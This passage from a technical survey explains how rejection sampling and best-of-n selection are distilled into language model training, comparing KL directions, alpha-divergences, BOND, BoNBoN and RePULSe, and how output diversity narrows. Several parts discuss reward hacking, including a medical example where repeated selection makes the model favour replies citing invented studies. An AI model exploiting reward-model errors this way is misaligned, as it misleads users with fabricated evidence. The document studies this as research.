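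In the second experiment, GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories, continued stories that had negative openings. A continuation passed the threshold only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98 for joy. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from the base model's 0.005 to 0.306, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted story from 200 to 3.3.

Prompting alone also raises the acceptance rate, but it reduces diversity. The next table compares only outputs that pass the filter. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others in its group, and similarity measures how close the texts are in meaning. Lower numbers mean more diversity.

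| Test and measure | Exact target | GUARD | Prompting, then filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing", 2-gram Self-BLEU | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| "Amazing", 5-gram Self-BLEU | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| "Amazing", similarity | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Stories, 2-gram Self-BLEU | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Stories, 5-gram Self-BLEU | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
| Stories, similarity | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

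The prompted model tended to use "amazing" near the start of a text and to write in generalities. Its stories turned cheerful too early. GUARD's outputs were close to the exact target on every measure, though the 0.633-nat divergence shows that similar diversity scores don't imply the same distribution.

These tests are narrow, since one used no prompt and the other used five story openings. A chat model has to handle prompts it never saw in training, and its acceptance rate could be much lower on some of them. The filter would still enforce the threshold on those prompts, but it would need more draws. Any mistakes in the score would also affect which outputs the filter accepts, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

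### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Developers often train reasoning models with a verifier, a program that marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The usual objective is

share of correct answers − β × KL(m ‖ p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. The best possible distribution is again an exponential tilt. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), leaves wrong answers alone, and rescales the total to 1.

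All correct answers get the same factor, so they keep their proportions from the base model. Wrong answers become rarer as β falls. If the base model is right 10% of the time, wrong answers make up 77% of the best distribution at β = 1, 5.7% at β = 0.2 and 0.04% at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues proved that, as β approaches zero, this distribution approaches the base model's distribution conditional on a correct answer. Reinforcement learning with a small penalty therefore has nearly the same target as threshold rejection.

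In practice, however, such training often makes a model's answers much less varied. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the divergence. Maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to the tilted distribution, which penalises wrong answers heavily but barely penalises a model for neglecting some of the correct ones. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly would cover all the correct answers. A real model usually can't match it, so training favours neglecting some correct answers over producing wrong ones.

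*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, of which the first three are correct. Dymetman also co-authored the GUARD paper and Kruszewski and colleagues' paper. This report adds the last column, forward KL from the target.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answers 4 and 5 | Correct | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
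| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Target | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Narrow model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.91 |

If training can reach only the broad model or the narrow one, β determines which scores better on the objective. The narrow model answers correctly 5 percentage points more often, but its divergence from the base model is 0.78 nats higher. It therefore scores better when 0.05 > 0.78β, or β is below about 0.064. Reducing β brings the ideal target closer to the threshold filter, but below this value it also gives the better score to the narrow model, which almost always gives answer 3. Under forward KL, the broad model scores much better.

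Developers can't fix this by directly minimising the reverse KL divergence to the threshold filter's distribution, because that divergence is infinite for any model with a nonzero chance of producing an output the filter would reject.

Other researchers attribute the narrowing to the reward itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that the KL penalty opposes it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly notes that the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct, not on how the model spreads its probability among correct answers. The example fits this account too, because the narrow model's advantage comes entirely from the reward term, and with β = 0 nothing in the objective favours variety. A developer who accepts this account could try a larger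 penalty before changing the divergence.

### Between forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the threshold filter's distribution as the target and replace reverse KL with a family of α-divergences. At α = 0 the divergence is forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches reverse KL. The training procedure generalises DPG. Apart from constants, a correct answer earns a reward of

(q(y)/m(y))^(1 − α)

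and a wrong answer earns nothing. At α = 0 this is DPG's weight. Near α = 1 every correct answer earns almost exactly 1, as in ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty.

They also proved that the divergence splits into two parts, one for wrong answers and one for the proportions among correct ones. If v is the share of correct answers and f is the model's distribution among them, the divergence is

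(1 − v^α) / (α(1 − α)) + v^α × D(f, q),

where D(f, q) is the α-divergence between f and the target. As α approaches 0, this turns into GUARD's identity. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit and swamps the second. The table shows how the balance shifts.

| α | Reward for a correct answer four times rarer than in the target | First part, if 4% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.04 |
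| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.999 | 1.001 | 40 |

Large rewards for rare answers make training noisy. For α of about 0.5 or less, the method is unstable unless the rewards are capped, and Kruszewski and colleagues cap them at 10. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes exact forward KL as intractable and instead matches the model to a target within each small group of sampled answers.

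### Coverage against precision in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the family on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They trained a prover with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 problems and held back 200 for testing. They generated 256 attempts at each test problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@256 is the share of problems for which at least one of the 256 attempts succeeds. They mainly compared the family with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that measures each answer's reward against the average for the same problem.

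| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Training with GRPO and no penalty made single attempts much more reliable, but the trained model solved 11 fewer problems than the original model when each had 256 attempts. The original model had already caught up by 16 attempts. On one problem that the researchers looked at closely, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times.

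Lowering α from 0.999 to 0.25 solved 14 more problems at pass@256 but reduced pass@1 by 9.7 percentage points. That trade makes sense in Lean, where a computer can easily pick the correct proof out of 256 attempts, but it would be a bad one for someone who reads only the first answer.

With α = 0.96, in the middle of the range, the model nearly matches GRPO's precision and solves ten more problems. The number solved probably varies by several problems by chance, though, since coverage was 84.5% at α = 0.95, 86.0% at 0.96 and 81.5% at 0.97.

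The results also partly support the rival account of narrowing. The GRPO run that narrowed had no KL penalty. With a strong reverse KL penalty, GRPO came within three problems of the best α-divergence model and within 1.3 points of its precision. For this task, having a KL penalty seems to matter more than its direction.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They also haven't determined whether α matters because different divergences have different best solutions or because they lead training along different paths. They warn that methods that preserve diversity follow the verifier less strictly, which is a minor problem for proofs but could be serious if the verifier enforces a safety policy.

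Other experiments give mixed results on which direction of KL works better. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries. On the benchmark that matched the training data, the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell from 75.0% to 67.7% with GRPO, 71.8% with reverse KL and 71.6% with forward KL. On a different database benchmark, it fell from 93.2% to 80.6% with either GRPO or reverse KL, but only to 85.7% with forward KL. Their penalty pulls the model towards its starting point on problems it could already solve reliably, so the test doesn't show which divergence best matches a filtered target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better on maths problems with a smaller model, probably because forward KL kept the answers too random.

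### Searching for the bad outputs

Forward KL barely penalizes the last failures in a bad tail, because failing once in a million outputs adds only about a millionth of a nat to the loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces one, which happens less often as the model improves.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to find the failures. Their method, RePULSe, repeats these steps:

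1. Draw outputs from the main model and update it with ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Draw outputs from the second model, which learns to imitate the main model's distribution multiplied by e^(−β × reward), where β here sets how strongly it favours low rewards.
3. Reweight these draws to match that distribution more closely, and train the main model to make them less likely.

Zhao and colleagues train the second model to produce outputs that are both bad and reasonably likely under the main model, so its target changes as the main model learns. They use forward KL so that the second model covers many kinds of failure. With reverse KL, it might cover only a few.

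They also tried a threshold version, in which the second model imitates the main model conditional on scoring below the threshold. This target is the exact complement of threshold rejection, and it did worse than the exponential version in limited tests. They suspect this is because the exponential version always pushes the search towards lower scores, whereas the threshold gives no guidance when no draws fall below it.

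In a toy test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended at a much lower probability, with nearly the same average reward.

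Larger tests used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the average reward, after a KL penalty, and the share of very low-scoring outputs, at least where that share was already small. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because the second model used half of the samples. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimised strings of text, though that test covered only ten prompts. The larger tests used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad outputs, so they don't show whether RePULSe removes failures that the reward model misses.

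RePULSe's advantage depended on training the main model almost to the point where it stopped improving. With a weaker KL penalty, more updates would still have helped, and standard methods given twice as many passes through the data did far better than RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues also note that a main model that already fails rarely may give the second model too little to learn from, and that a capable second model could do serious harm if someone stole or leaked it. Since the main model is still a softmax model, its failure rate never reaches zero. A developer who needs every output to pass the threshold still has to filter, but if only one output in 10,000 fails, the filter adds 0.01% to the average number of draws.

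## Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n generates n candidates for every reply, and the user can't see any of the reply until all n are complete. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason best-of-n won't work in a live voice system. Distillation moves the sampling and selection into training, as it does for threshold rejection.

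Best-of-n is in one way easier to imitate than a threshold filter, because it leaves every output some probability. The reverse KL is therefore finite, and developers can minimise it directly.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

The basic method is to draw n outputs for each prompt, keep the one with the highest score and fine-tune the model on it. Like fine-tuning on accepted outputs, this minimises forward KL to the filter's distribution, here that of best-of-n, so a flexible enough model with enough data would reproduce best-of-n. Meta used this method for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, according to *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), and repeated the selection and fine-tuning over several rounds, according to *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024).

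The recipe discards n − 1 of every n outputs after the developer has generated and scored them. The losing outputs contain useful information, because the winner alone doesn't show why it scored highest. A winning reply about the stained shirt might mention cotton, wine and cold water. Fine-tuning on that reply makes all three mentions more likely, even if the losing replies also mentioned cotton and wine and the winner scored higher only because it mentioned cold water.

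Fine-tuning a model on best-of-n samples did badly in experiments. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, on the best of eight samples and found only a marginal improvement over the base model. Amini and colleagues tried values of n from 10 to 600 on a model that writes film reviews, and found that the fine-tuned models moved too far from the base model for the reward they gained. The method has the right optimum in theory, so the poor results are likely due to too little data and imperfect fitting.

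### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring of the n samples. It relies on a property of best-of-n that holds for any reward model without ties. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n u^(n−1), so it changes the log-odds between the best and worst samples by

(n − 1) × (ln(rank of best) − ln(rank of worst)).

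The average of ln(rank) is −1/n for the best of n samples and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average change in log-odds is therefore

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, this is 18.15, so best-of-8 typically raises the probability of the best sample relative to the worst by a factor of about 76 million. Nearly all of that comes from making the worst sample less likely, since the best becomes only about three times as likely.

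Write c for this average and m for the model in training. The loss for each prompt is

α × (−ln m(best)) + (1 − α) × (gap − c)²,

where the gap is how much training has changed the log-odds between the two samples so far. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winner. The second uses the loser, but it has a loophole: training can widen the gap by making both samples less likely, as long as the loser falls further. The lost probability then has to go to other outputs, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. The first term closes the loophole by keeping the winner likely. They set α to 0.005 so that the two terms contribute about equally.

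The second term defines best-of-n only approximately, because c is the average change in log-odds, and the true change varies from pair to pair. Exact best-of-2 has an average squared error of 1, while exponential tilting of the rank with strength 2 has an error of 1/3 and so fits the term better. The difference has little effect on the win rate, which is 66.7% for best-of-2 and 65.7% for exponential tilting.

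The experiments used eight samples per prompt, on about 107,000 dialogue examples and 15,000 posts to summarise. The comparison methods were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a variant called IPO, which both train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. BoNBoN gave a better trade-off than either, even when they used the same best and worst samples. The dialogue model that Gui and colleagues chose for examples had a win rate of about 85%, compared with 88.9% for exact best-of-8. They used one off-the-shelf reward model both to rank the training samples and to score the results, so these win rates measure how well the model imitates the filter, not whether people prefer its replies.

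### Best-of-n as a reinforcement learning problem

Without ties, the logarithm of an output's probability under best-of-n is ln p(y) + (n − 1) ln u + ln n, where u is its reward rank. Substituting this into the reverse KL gives

KL(m ‖ best-of-n) = KL(m ‖ p) − (n − 1) × (average of ln u under m) − ln n.

The last term is a constant. Minimising reverse KL is therefore the same as maximising

(n − 1) × (average of ln u) − KL(m ‖ p).

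This is the usual RLHF objective with a KL penalty of weight 1 and a reward of (n − 1) ln u in place of the reward model's score. Dividing by n − 1 gives an equivalent objective with a reward of ln u and a penalty weight of 1/(n − 1), so n sets the strength of the penalty. When individual outputs have noticeable probability, matching best-of-n exactly requires a correction to the reward, which Sessa and colleagues show is at most ln n.

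For n = 8, the reward is 0 at the top of the ranking, −0.7 at rank 0.9, −4.9 at the median and −32 at rank 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this reward is more robust to reward hacking than the raw score. This is plausible when the error is in the size of a score, because an output with an extremely high score still gets a reward of 0. The reward doesn't help when the scores put outputs in the wrong order. In the medical example, replies with invented studies rank highest, so a perfectly trained model would produce them as often as best-of-n does.

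### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimise the reverse KL alone. Their method works like this:

1. Before training, draw M outputs for each prompt from the base model and score them.
2. During training, draw one output from the model in training and estimate its rank as the share of the M stored scores below its own.
3. Use the estimated rank to calculate the reward, and update the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

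A larger n needs no extra draws, because n only affects how step 3 calculates the reward. Estimating ranks from 32 draws per prompt took ten minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting model was competitive with models trained using more draws. A statistical test found no difference between estimates from 250 draws and estimates from 600 draws on any of 5,000 prompts.

However, that test compares whole distributions and isn't very sensitive to the top few ranks, which matter most when n is large. Suppose n = 100 and an output's true rank is 0.99, so its reward should be −1.0. With M = 200, the estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.7. Sessa and colleagues also warn that a larger n makes the target more sensitive to errors in the ranks.

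In the first experiment, a GPT-2 model continued film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Amini and colleagues trained about 33 models with each method, varying the strength of selection, and looked for the models that no other trained model beat on both reward and divergence. The table shows each method's share of those models.

| Method | Judged by win rate | Judged by average score |
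|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| Ordinary RLHF with PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

Filtering with best-of-n itself did better than any of the trained models. BoNBoN's poor result may not be reliable, because Amini and colleagues' paper gives BoNBoN's constant as 1/c instead of c. This could be just a misprint, but if their code had the same error, training would have aimed for a gap of 0.055 instead of 18.15 at n = 8.

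The second experiment used n = 100 to train Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate, larger reward model to evaluate the results. Variational best-of-n had clearly higher win rates than ordinary RLHF at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, where a model favours its most likely tokens more strongly, and similar win rates at 0.75 and 1. The models were trained only on posts about relationships, but did about as well on other subjects.

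### BOND

Sessa and colleagues' method, BOND, minimises a weighted sum of the two directions:

(1 − β) × KL(best-of-n ‖ m) + β × KL(m ‖ best-of-n).

The forward KL part is fine-tuning on winners, and the reverse KL part is reinforcement learning with the log-rank reward. In tests on news summaries with n = 8, each rank was estimated from 16 base-model draws. Weighting the two parts equally brought the model closer to best-of-8, in both forward and reverse KL, than either part alone. It also raised the average log-rank about as much as reverse KL alone did, while forward KL alone raised it less.

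Drawing sixteen outputs per prompt takes a lot of compute, so the practical version, J-BOND, draws three. Two come from an "anchor", a slowly updated copy of the model in training, and one comes from the model itself. The forward part fine-tunes the model on the better of the two anchor outputs. For the reverse part, the model's own output gets a reward of −ln 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor outputs, and 0 otherwise. Sessa and colleagues chose −ln 16 because an output of median rank scores below both anchor outputs a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −ln 2, which equals the logarithm of its rank, 1/2.

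The approximation is worst for the lowest-ranked outputs, where the log-rank reward is most negative. At rank 0.01, the average J-BOND reward is −2.72, while the true log-rank is −4.61. At rank 0.0001, the true value is −9.21, but J-BOND's reward can't go below −2.77. J-BOND may therefore leave more of the worst outputs than exact best-of-n would, although its forward part also pushes the model away from poor outputs.

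Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with ordinary reinforcement learning at four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 1, on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open-weight models. J-BOND gained more reward for a given divergence than reinforcement learning did at any of the four strengths. They plot this result as curves but don't give numbers.

| Method | What it minimises | Draws per prompt in the main tests |
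|---|---|---|
| BoNBoN | Forward KL plus the best-worst term | 8, before training |
| Variational best-of-n | Reverse KL | 200 before training, then 1 per update |
| BOND | Both directions | 16 to estimate ranks, plus those for training |
| J-BOND | Both directions, for best-of-2 from the anchor | 3 per update |

### Later methods and current use

Google used J-BOND to train several open-weight models in 2024, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of BOND and of two methods for averaging several models' weights. The rewards in this phase included human feedback, the results of running code, and correct answers to maths problems.

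Developers can skip the reward model when a program can check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, Mellum 2, whose training ends with a variant of GRPO and programmatic checks, and gives the noise in learned reward models as a reason for avoiding them. With a pass-or-fail score, imitating best-of-n is the same as imitating threshold rejection with a cap of n draws.

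Best-and-worst training is still used where the score is a matter of degree. The voice study mentioned at the start of this section takes the lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, generates alternatives, and trains the model with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. It compares this with other methods, including fine-tuning on the highest-scoring candidate alone.

Other researchers keep best-of-n at answering time and train the model to work well with it. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) maximises the expected top score among k replies. The method draws a batch of replies, forms every possible group of k, and credits each reply with the top score in every group it belongs to. Suppose four replies score 0, 0, 0 and 1, and k is 2. The successful reply is in three of the six pairs, each with a top score of 1, so it earns 3/6. Each failed reply is in one pair with a top score of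 1, so it earns 1/6. Ordinary training on average reward gives the failures no credit. The method therefore discourages the model less from trying unusual approaches that often fail, but the developer still has to generate k replies for each one the model returns.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far the average reward of one output from a trained model can fall below that of best-of-K sampling from the model that generated the training samples. The bound grows with the strength of the KL penalty and with the training loss.

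### Side effects on length and variety

Gui and colleagues measured reply length as well as KL divergence, because readers notice length and training can change it a lot. DPO and IPO models with win rates similar to BoNBoN's moved much further from the base model than BoNBoN did and changed reply length much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average.

A model that stays close to the base model also keeps its faults. When Gui and colleagues asked whether the world is flat or round, the base model generated a defense of the flat-Earth view. The BoNBoN model's reply still began with the claim that the world is largely flat, followed by a statement that measurements suggest it is roughly spherical.

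None of the three main studies appears to have measured diversity. Sessa and colleagues tracked reward, divergence and log-rank, while Amini and colleagues tracked reward, win rate and divergence. Amini and colleagues also tested several sampling temperatures, but those tests show how reward changes with temperature, not how much the replies to one prompt differ. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiments, an RLHF model gave nearly the same summary every time, which shows why diversity needs a separate test. A distilled model could match best-of-n's win rate and still produce far fewer kinds of reply than best-of-n does, particularly if it is trained with reverse KL.

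### What happens over several rounds

One round of perfect training gives a model whose single draws match best-of-n. To improve it further, a developer can apply the filter to the new model and train again. If the model already imitates best-of-m, one of its outputs has rank at most u with probability u^m, measured against the original base model. The best of n such outputs has rank at most u with probability

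(u^m)^n = u^(mn).

Taking the best of m samples from a best-of-n distribution is exactly best-of-mn. Sessa and colleagues use this property to reach large values of n with little compute, since ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would amount to best-of-1,024. In their summarisation tests, reward levelled off when they trained towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, but kept rising when they repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4. The reward for a given divergence was about the same either way. J-BOND's anchor moves throughout training, so the developer effectively chooses n by deciding when to stop.

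With a fixed threshold, by contrast, every output passes after one perfect round, so filtering again adds ln(1/1), or 0 nats. But if the developer resets the threshold each round to accept the top tenth of the current model's outputs, two rounds keep the top 1% of the original model's outputs, and three keep the top 0.1%.

The next table compares three perfect rounds of each. "Effective replies" assumes that the base model has 1,000 equally likely replies with different scores. The true win rate comes from the medical example, where the reward model gives its highest scores to the one reply in a thousand that cites an invented study.

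| Filter and measure | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-10** | | | |
| KL from the original model (nats) | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 |
| Effective replies | 246 | 27 | 2.8 |
| True win rate | 90.0% | 89.6% | 36.8% |
| **Fixed threshold, original top tenth** | | | |
| KL from the original model (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Effective replies | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True win rate | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
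| **Threshold reset to the top tenth** | | | |
| KL from the original model (nats) | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Effective replies | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| True win rate | 94.1% | 89.6% | 0.05% |

The fixed threshold moves the model further than best-of-10 does in the first round, but then stops moving it. Best-of-10 and the reset threshold keep pushing the model toward higher reward, and by the third round the reward model's error dominates. Resetting the threshold gives later rounds something to improve, but it removes the main protection that a threshold offers during repeated training.

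Mixing the base model back in after each round can also stop the compounding. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-n converges with or without this mixing. Without it, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs. With suitable mixing weights, it converges to an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model. Each copy maximises the average logarithm of its chance of scoring at least as high as the other, minus β times its KL divergence from the base model.

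How far the model moves in the end depends strongly on β. If there are no ties and no single output is likely, the repeated update takes one best-of-n distribution to another, so the limit is easy to calculate. For β above 1 it is best-of-N with

N = β/(β − 1).

With β = 2, repeated rounds settle at best-of-2, and with β = 1.1 they settle at best-of-11. At β = 1 or below, selection keeps getting stronger until so few outputs remain that the approximation no longer holds. A penalty that would keep a single round at a moderate n can therefore be too weak when the model's outputs are compared with its own improving outputs. Yang, Mei and colleagues also propose an algorithm that uses the win rate instead of its logarithm. They report that it performs at least as well as J-BOND with less sampling and computation.

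### How a fixed threshold can still narrow a model

The fixed threshold's row stays at 100 effective replies because the calculation assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit. In practice, each round trains on a finite set of accepted outputs, and some acceptable replies will be missing by chance. If the next round samples from the new model, a missing reply is unlikely to return.

Suppose each round collects N accepted replies to a prompt, and the new model reproduces their proportions exactly. Each round, the chance that two of the model's replies differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N. With ten accepted replies per round, that chance falls by an average of 27% over three rounds, even though the threshold stays the same and every lost reply would have passed it. A real model also learns from other prompts and doesn't copy its samples exactly, so these figures don't predict how much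 variety it would lose.

Errors in fitting can have the same effect. If training slightly favours common replies, so that their odds against rarer ones rise by 10% each round, a four-to-one ratio becomes 5.3 to one after three rounds. The threshold does not correct this, because both replies pass. Drawing every round's samples from the original base model avoids the accumulation, but the acceptance rate then stays at its original level. DPG, the method that GUARD uses, can draw from the model in training because it weights the samples to restore the base model's proportions.

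*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, June 2026) shows a related kind of narrowing in an experiment that uses neither filter. A student model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks them. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, receives one of the correct attempts as input. Training then moves the student's probabilities, token by token, towards the teacher's. This differs from fine-tuning on accepted outputs, where the student would simply copy correct answers.

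The teacher tends to favour answers that resemble the example it was just shown, which is usually a common answer. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 80% of the time and correct answer B 20% of the time. The teacher's odds of A over B are nine to one when the example is A, but only three to two when it is B. With no other penalty, the best possible student's log odds are the average of the teacher's, weighted by how often each example appears. Its odds of A over B are therefore about 6.3 to one, up from four to one. Exact reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would leave them at four to one, because both answers earn the same reward.

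Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on finding paths through graphs. Each graph had several valid routes through different categories of object, such as birds or fruits, and some routes were easier than others. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but more attempts solved few additional problems. Over 64 attempts per graph, its paths covered fewer categories than the paths from models trained with GRPO. Self-distillation failed completely on a harder set in which some routes to the target no longer worked.

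The results were similar on four sets of multiple-choice science questions, where self-distillation was more accurate than GRPO on the first attempt but gained less from extra attempts. GRPO's answers on the graphs also varied fairly little, but they varied considerably more when the researchers added a reward for taking different routes.

These experiments show that a training method can favour common correct answers even when a pass-or-fail check treats all correct answers alike. In a toy version with two equally rewarded groups of actions, self-distillation settled on the group that the starting model slightly preferred, at every strength of KL penalty the researchers tried. GRPO kept both groups whenever it had a KL penalty. The experiments don't measure the losses from chance described above, because the teacher's preference would narrow the student's range of outputs even with unlimited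 samples.
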